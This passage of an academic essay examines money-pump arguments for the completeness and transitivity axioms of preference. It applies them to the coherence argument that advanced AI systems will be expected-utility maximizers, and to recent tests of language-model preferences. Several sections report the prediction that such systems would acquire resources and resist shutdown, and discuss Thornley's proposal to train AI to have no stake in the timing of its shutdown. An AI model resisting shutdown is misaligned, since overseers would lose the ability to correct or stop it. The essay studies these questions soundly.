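He raises the objection about revised preferences against agents that fill gaps in their preferences only when they face a choice. On his account, an agent that has not yet compared two options may have no gap between them. But if comparing them would reveal a gap that the agent must then close to avoid exploitation, the gap was irrational.

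These objections have most force against agents with cyclic preferences, who can keep to a plan only by resisting something they prefer. Agents with a gap don't face this conflict. Under the sixth version, the Conservative Approach, they should follow the plan unless they prefer to depart from it. Gustafsson accepts that if rationality required this, his argument for completeness would fail.

His reply concerns offer 4. The agent planned to keep the egg and now must choose between the egg and the album minus a dollar. It had never preferred the egg to the album minus a dollar. Presumably it rejected a plan ending with the album minus a dollar only because it could have had the album for nothing. That option is gone, so departing from the plan does not seem irrational.

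This may show that the agent is free to break its plan, but not that it will, or that keeping to the plan would be a mistake. Gustafsson needs the precaution principle to get from "breaking the plan would not be irrational" to "the agent may not rely on keeping it". Someone who thinks an agent may rely on its own known and harmless habits will reject that principle, and status quo maintenance is such a habit. Unlike a plan, it depends on what the agent holds now, not on what it decided earlier. Gustafsson could still ask why the agent should care which object it holds. Mandler would answer that it doesn't have to care about that for its own sake, because the policy protects things it does care about.

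### Transitivity after completeness

Gustafsson's argument for transitivity begins with a money pump against strict cycles that works even on agents with foresight. Suppose the job candidate with the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A holds contract A. The dean offers to let the candidate keep A for a small payment. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers B, and if the candidate refuses again, C. At the last offer the candidate would take C over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus the payment, so the candidate pays to keep A.

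The coffee drinker's preferences are complete and intransitive but contain no strict cycle. The shortest pattern of this kind is A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A. Gustafsson turns it into a strict cycle in two ways. One assumes that if the agent is indifferent between two options, souring one makes the agent prefer the other. Souring A slightly gives A⁻, which the agent still prefers to B. Since C ∼ A, the agent prefers C to A⁻. Souring C slightly enough gives C⁻, which the agent still prefers to A⁻. Since B ∼ C, the agent prefers B to C⁻. The result is the cycle B ≻ C⁻ ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. Gustafsson admits that the assumption about souring is a special case of transitivity.

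The other way avoids this problem by using gambles on three possible events.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

G₁ gives a better outcome than G₂ in event 1 and an outcome at least as good in the other events, so the agent should prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, it should prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. These three preferences form a strict cycle.

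Neither method covers an agent who weakly prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. Gustafsson rules out that agent only by appeal to completeness, so if the Precaution Money Pump fails, his argument for transitivity fails too. Without assuming completeness, he can still defend the weaker condition that if a chain of weak preferences runs from one option to another, the agent does not strictly prefer the last option to the first.

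In the *Introduction* (2025) to *Economics without Preferences*, by contrast, Mandler says that a case for transitivity should not assume completeness, because the harm might then come from completeness and intransitivity together, not from intransitivity alone. The example above, in which the agent must choose x over z to avoid a dominated outcome, meets this condition.

### Small improvements

The choice between the axioms also arises when you prefer neither of two options to the other, even after one is slightly improved. Suppose you prefer neither a career as a lawyer nor one as a philosopher, and an extra $1,000 for the lawyer would not change that. As with the egg and the album, your preferences are either incomplete or intransitive. Many philosophers assume transitivity and treat such cases as a strong objection to completeness, known as the "small-improvement argument".

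Raleigh (2023), in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, points out that the small-improvement argument can also be used against transitivity. If completeness holds, you must be indifferent between the philosopher's career and both versions of the lawyer's, which violates transitivity. One could give up either axiom, or deny that a fully rational person would have these preferences.

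Raleigh concludes that choosing between the axioms requires independent reasons. He has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice, but he does not think money-pump arguments can justify it, since those for transitivity assume completeness.

Mandler's test of harm does not supply the missing reason on the judgment reading. The test counted against an agent that strictly prefers x to y and y to z but does not always choose x over z. The career example has only one strict preference, for the better-paid lawyer's career over the original. An agent that swaps only for something it strictly prefers will never give up the better-paid career for the philosopher's and then take the original lawyer's career. This is true whether one describes the agent as having a gap or intransitive indifference. The test distinguishes the two descriptions only if indifference, unlike a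 gap, commits an agent to accepting a swap.

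## What the argument means for predictions about advanced AI, 2007 to 2026

Money pumps also underlie a well-known prediction about artificial intelligence. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to derive expected-utility maximization from the need to avoid "vulnerabilities", meaning ways of losing resources for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, later argued that an agent whose behaviour does not fit expected utility must be hurting itself by its own standards somewhere. The philosopher Elliott Thornley collects many such statements. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the coherence argument behind them roughly as follows:

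1. Unless an agent is representable as an expected-utility maximizer, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will be representable as expected-utility maximizers.

Writers who accept the conclusion often add that such systems will acquire resources and resist being shut down.

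Mandler and Gustafsson ask what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is used to predict what capable systems will be like. That prediction needs some process that makes systems obey the axioms. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, suggests that an agent might notice its losses and revise its preferences, that designers or selection might favour coherent agents, or that coherent agents might outcompete the rest. Each of these processes depends on incoherence causing losses, so none of them would lead an agent to obey an axiom that it can violate without losing anything.

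### The dilemma applied to machines

Mandler wrote about economics, and Thornley argues against completeness without citing him. Applying Mandler's dilemma to the coherence argument is therefore an inference from his work, though a fairly direct one.

If preferences are defined by choices, any system that has to act has complete preferences, but it can avoid losses without its choices being transitive. A machine could behave like the woman with the scooter, the car and the bike.

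On the judgment reading, an agent faces some pressure to avoid cycles but none to judge every pair of options. To get an expected-utility maximizer, one has to take completeness from the choice reading and transitivity from the judgment reading.

The theorems that people cite for the first premise do not establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the axioms to expected utility and does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does concern them, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Thornley's post, objected that these are still theorems about coherence, and that one could equally say there are no impossibility theorems about voting. That is a fair complaint about the title. Thornley replied that his target is the claim that every agent that fails to maximize expected utility will pursue a dominated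 strategy in some situation, and none of the theorems establishes that.

Yudkowsky answered that when an agent has no preference between two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump, and the agent has no reason to object. This works on an agent that accepts every swap it does not judge worse, but not on one that has a policy for such cases.

### Never take less than you turned down

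Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. In Gustafsson's single-souring pump, an agent following this policy that swaps the Fabergé egg for the wedding album will then refuse to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because it has already turned down the egg. By its own judgment, it loses nothing by refusing, since it has a preferential gap between those two options.

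The policy never forces an agent that foresees its later options to act against a strict preference. Suppose the agent turned down A earlier and now faces B and C. The policy forbids B, because the agent judges A better than B. If the agent also judged B better than C, the policy would make it take C against that preference. But by transitivity the agent would then judge A better than C too. Both remaining options would be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

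The reasoning extends to any finite number of outcomes. Foresight guarantees that the agent can still reach some outcome s that is no worse than anything it turned down. If it can reach something strictly better than s, it can keep moving to better outcomes until it reaches an outcome t that no reachable outcome beats. If the agent had turned down some r ≻ t, transitivity would give r ≻ s, which contradicts the choice of s. So t satisfies both the policy and the agent's preferences.

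The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will face, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Thornley defends the last two assumptions by noting that if they fail, one can blame a loss on the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning rather than on its preferences. The transitivity assumption is justified only if preferences are understood as judgments, because no argument has established it for preferences understood as choices.

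Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump is a harder test. The agent holds the egg, and keeps it for free if it refuses four offers in turn. Working backwards, the policy has these effects:

| Offer | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 4: album minus $1 | It has turned down the album, so it refuses and keeps the egg |
| 3: album | It is choosing between the album and the free egg, and may take either |
| 2: egg minus $2 | It has turned down the egg minus $1, so it refuses |
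| 1: egg minus $1 | If it expects to end with the egg, it refuses |

The policy makes the agent's choice at offer 4 depend on an option that is no longer available, which violates decision-tree separability. Thornley points out that the coherence argument relies on separability as a prediction that advanced systems' choices will not depend on options they passed up. Someone can doubt that prediction and still believe that rational agents ought to ignore lost options.

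At offer 1, the policy as worded still lets the agent pay a dollar for an egg it could have kept, because the agent has not yet turned anything down. This can happen if the agent expects to take the album at offer 3. Its first decision is then between the egg minus a dollar and the album, and it has a gap between them. To prevent this, the policy must also cover options the agent could still reach later.

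In his post *Why Subagents?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that an agent trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has, a policy called status quo maintenance. Thornley objects that this policy fails in a related case, the "single-sweetening" pump, where the agent can get the egg plus a dollar only by first accepting the album.

Thornley later adopted a stronger policy, the Caprice Rule, which handles both cases. The agent rules out any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something it strictly prefers, and picks arbitrarily among the rest. In the sweetening case it may end with the album or with the egg plus a dollar, but not with the plain egg.

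The policy also needs to be changed to handle uncertainty. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a gamble that could pay $200, loses, and is then offered $49. The original policy would forbid it to take the $49, leaving it with nothing. In response to a case like this, Thornley restricted the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down. He says an agent that ends up with less through bad luck has no reason to revise its preferences.

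### Whether agents would fill their gaps anyway

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent that can safely have incomplete preferences might still do better with complete ones. Wentworth also retracts his earlier view that incomplete preferences need not lead to a dominated strategy. In their example, David and John share a pizza and swap it only if both like the new topping better.

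| Topping | Utility for David | Utility for John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have a gap between anchovy and each of the others, the same pattern as with the scooter, the car and the bike. They will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni, although both of them would be happier after the two swaps.

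John and David sign a contract before any offers arrive. Under it, John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy with probability p, and David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with probability q. Raising p makes them more likely to end up with anchovy and raising q makes them less likely to, so suitable values of p and q leave the chance of anchovy unchanged while they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less. Both gain, and if both give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking of the toppings.

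Thornley replied that the gain exists only because David and John judge each swap separately. An agent that plans ahead and follows the Caprice Rule already accepts anchovy when it knows it can then trade it for pepperoni. An agent that does not plan ahead will not notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell concede that it is odd for their agents to be short-sighted when trading but far-sighted when signing contracts. They suggest that this combination fits cases where a designer or the training process shapes the agent's preferences beforehand.

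That case matters for AI because training shapes these systems, but Thornley's counterexample shows that training doesn't always favour completeness. Suppose a trainer considers two situations equally likely. In one, only an agent that picks the album can go on to get the egg plus a dollar. In the other, only an agent that picks the egg can go on to get the album plus a dollar. If a short-sighted agent picks the egg with probability p, its chance of a dominated outcome is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p, so fixing its choice in advance doesn't help. However, the example works only if the two situations are equally likely, and Wentworth expects such ties to be rare in a world with many possible trades. He also doubts that real agents know their future trades well enough to plan around them. Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain route as a lottery over its possible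 outcomes.

The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley proposes training AI systems to have preferential gaps between earlier and later shutdown, so that they will not give up anything to stop someone from switching them off. If capable agents tended to fill their gaps, the proposal would fail. Thornley concedes that the reason agents usually have to protect their preferences from change does not obviously extend to protecting their gaps.

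*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives the most precise defence of agents with incomplete preferences. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts one or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is invulnerable under certainty, and also under uncertainty if it reasons backwards from later choices.

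Petersen's agents do not even need transitive preferences, only Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. An agent that prefers x to y and y to z but has a gap between x and z meets this condition. Suzumura-consistent preferences that are also complete must be transitive. So an agent can violate both of Mandler's axioms and still avoid every loss described in the coherence argument, if it plans well.

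### When does a policy become a preference?

Another critic, Charlie Steiner, argued in a comment on Thornley's post that an agent that acts consistently with its past choices will look from the outside as though it has complete preferences, especially after many choices. Another commenter went further, arguing that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so if an agent's behaviour is complete, its preferences are too.

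Whether this is right depends on what "preference" means. Suppose an agent has turned down the egg and now reliably takes the album over the egg minus a dollar. If a preference is a reliable choice, the policy has given the agent a new preference and so filled a gap in its preferences. If a preference is a judgment, the agent has no new preference, because it still does not think the album is better and might have chosen the egg minus a dollar if it had never been offered the plain egg. Thornley accepts that adopting the policy amounts to forming a preference on the first definition. He favors a more demanding one, on which an agent that prefers x to y must also take opportunities to make x more likely and y less likely.

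Mandler's dilemma applies here too. If the critics treat the agent as a black box, they can count its preferences as complete, but they can't then assume that its choices are transitive. Its choice between the album and the soured egg depends on what it has turned down, so no single ranking of the objects can describe its choices.

Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict which one it will reach, but that doesn't show that it preferred that one or had to choose it. One objection is that this merely moves the completion to the start, when the agent adopts its plan. For agents that meet choices they had not conceived of, Petersen proves that no completion occurs if no new options appear, and that if new ones do appear, some sets of options will always remain unranked, however many choices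 the agent faces.

### Whole histories

Both axioms can hold on the choice reading if the options are whole histories of the world. "Keeping the bike" and "swapping the scooter for the bike" are then different options, so the woman's choices no longer conflict. Grace describes how Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this idea against the coherence argument. A creature that twitches on the ground maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to whatever it in fact does in each possible history and 0 to everything else.

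If preferences are over whole histories, the axioms hold but rule out almost nothing. Knowing that a system maximizes some utility function over histories therefore gives no reason to expect it to gather resources or resist shutdown. Broome's traveller example raised the same problem for transitivity. Thornley uses this problem to answer the black-box view. An agent that pays to go from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate and back is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but perhaps not if it cares about sequences of trades. Predicting whether it will stop trading requires specifying which of these it cares about.

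Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but thinks coherence still matters because it constrains combinations of behaviour and internal preferences. Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evening. Some utility function fits this sequence. But if the program actually wants both a better membership and to save money, and weighs these inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

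This is a good reply to Shah, and it commits the coherence argument to the judgment reading. On that reading, the pressure Grace describes acts on conflicts, and a gap in preferences need not be a conflict. She predicts that a creature willing to leave the price of a red ball anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. Mandler's mug owner has a similar range between her buying and selling prices, and she loses nothing by it. Grace also notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, so the forces she describes may be weak. Bales (2023), in *Philosophical Studies*, likewise concludes that the simple argument from avoiding exploitation to expected utility fails, though he thinks we can learn something from its failure about how to model advanced AI.

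### Measuring the axioms in language models

Researchers have begun to test language models for completeness and transitivity, mostly treating preferences as choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their choices between pairs of outcomes contain fewer cycles and become more confident. It treats the growing confidence as a form of completeness. But a model that splits its answers evenly between two outcomes might be indifferent between them or might not rank them at all, and a measure of confidence gives both cases the same score.

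*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses an even weaker notion of completeness, which turns the old argument from forced choice into a measurement. Its completeness index is the probability that a model's answer comes from the menu it was given. If the menu is A and B, a model that picks between them at random would score a perfect 1 for completeness, because it puts no probability on any other answer.

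A test of transitivity in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) shows how much depends on the treatment of uncertain answers. The model judges which of two moral violations is worse, for pairs drawn from seven principles. Let P(x, y) be the probability that it judges violating x to be worse than violating y, so that P(y, x) = 1 − P(x, y). The model passes at threshold λ if there is some ranking of the seven principles such that

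P(x, y) ≥ λ whenever the ranking puts x above y,

where λ is at least 0.5 and below 1. A model that favours x over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability 0.6, fails at every threshold, because no ranking fits all three. But a model that answers every question at random passes at λ = 0.5, and fits all 5,040 possible rankings equally well. Raising λ makes such a model fail, but the test then counts its indecision as a failure to have a transitive ranking.

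*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does not assume that a model has a single ranking. It draws pairs from four datasets, on city populations, atomic half-lives, jokes and moral dilemmas, and presents each pair to models in both orders and in several wordings. It reports that several rankings predict the models' choices better than one. Sets of rankings are also commonly used to represent an agent with preferential gaps, which strictly prefers x to y only if every ranking places x above y. However, a model that switches between complete rankings from one question to the next would produce similar data, and the paper's definition of completeness counts only strict preference and indifference.

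Language models may also be unable to give fully coherent answers to separate questions. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that predicting the next word has the wrong structure for rational choice. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". If it always outputs the likelier answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm that one of them is true. Goldstein argues that choices made this way must be intransitive, and so open to money pumps, if the model's probabilities respect the meanings of sentences and leave some uncertainty about its preferences.

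His result applies mainly when someone puts each question to the model separately. Within a single conversation, the model can take its earlier answers into account, and Goldstein suggests that the agent, if there is one, may exist only for the length of that conversation. Thornley's policy has the same limit, because a system can't refuse options worse than one it turned down earlier unless it has some record of that choice.

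None of these measures of completeness can detect a preferential gap. To look for one, a researcher would have to apply the sweetening test. This means finding two outcomes between which the model has no reliable preference, improving one so that the model reliably prefers it to the original version in a direct comparison, and checking whether the model now prefers the improved outcome to the other one. If it still had no preference, that would show a gap only if the model's preferences were transitive.
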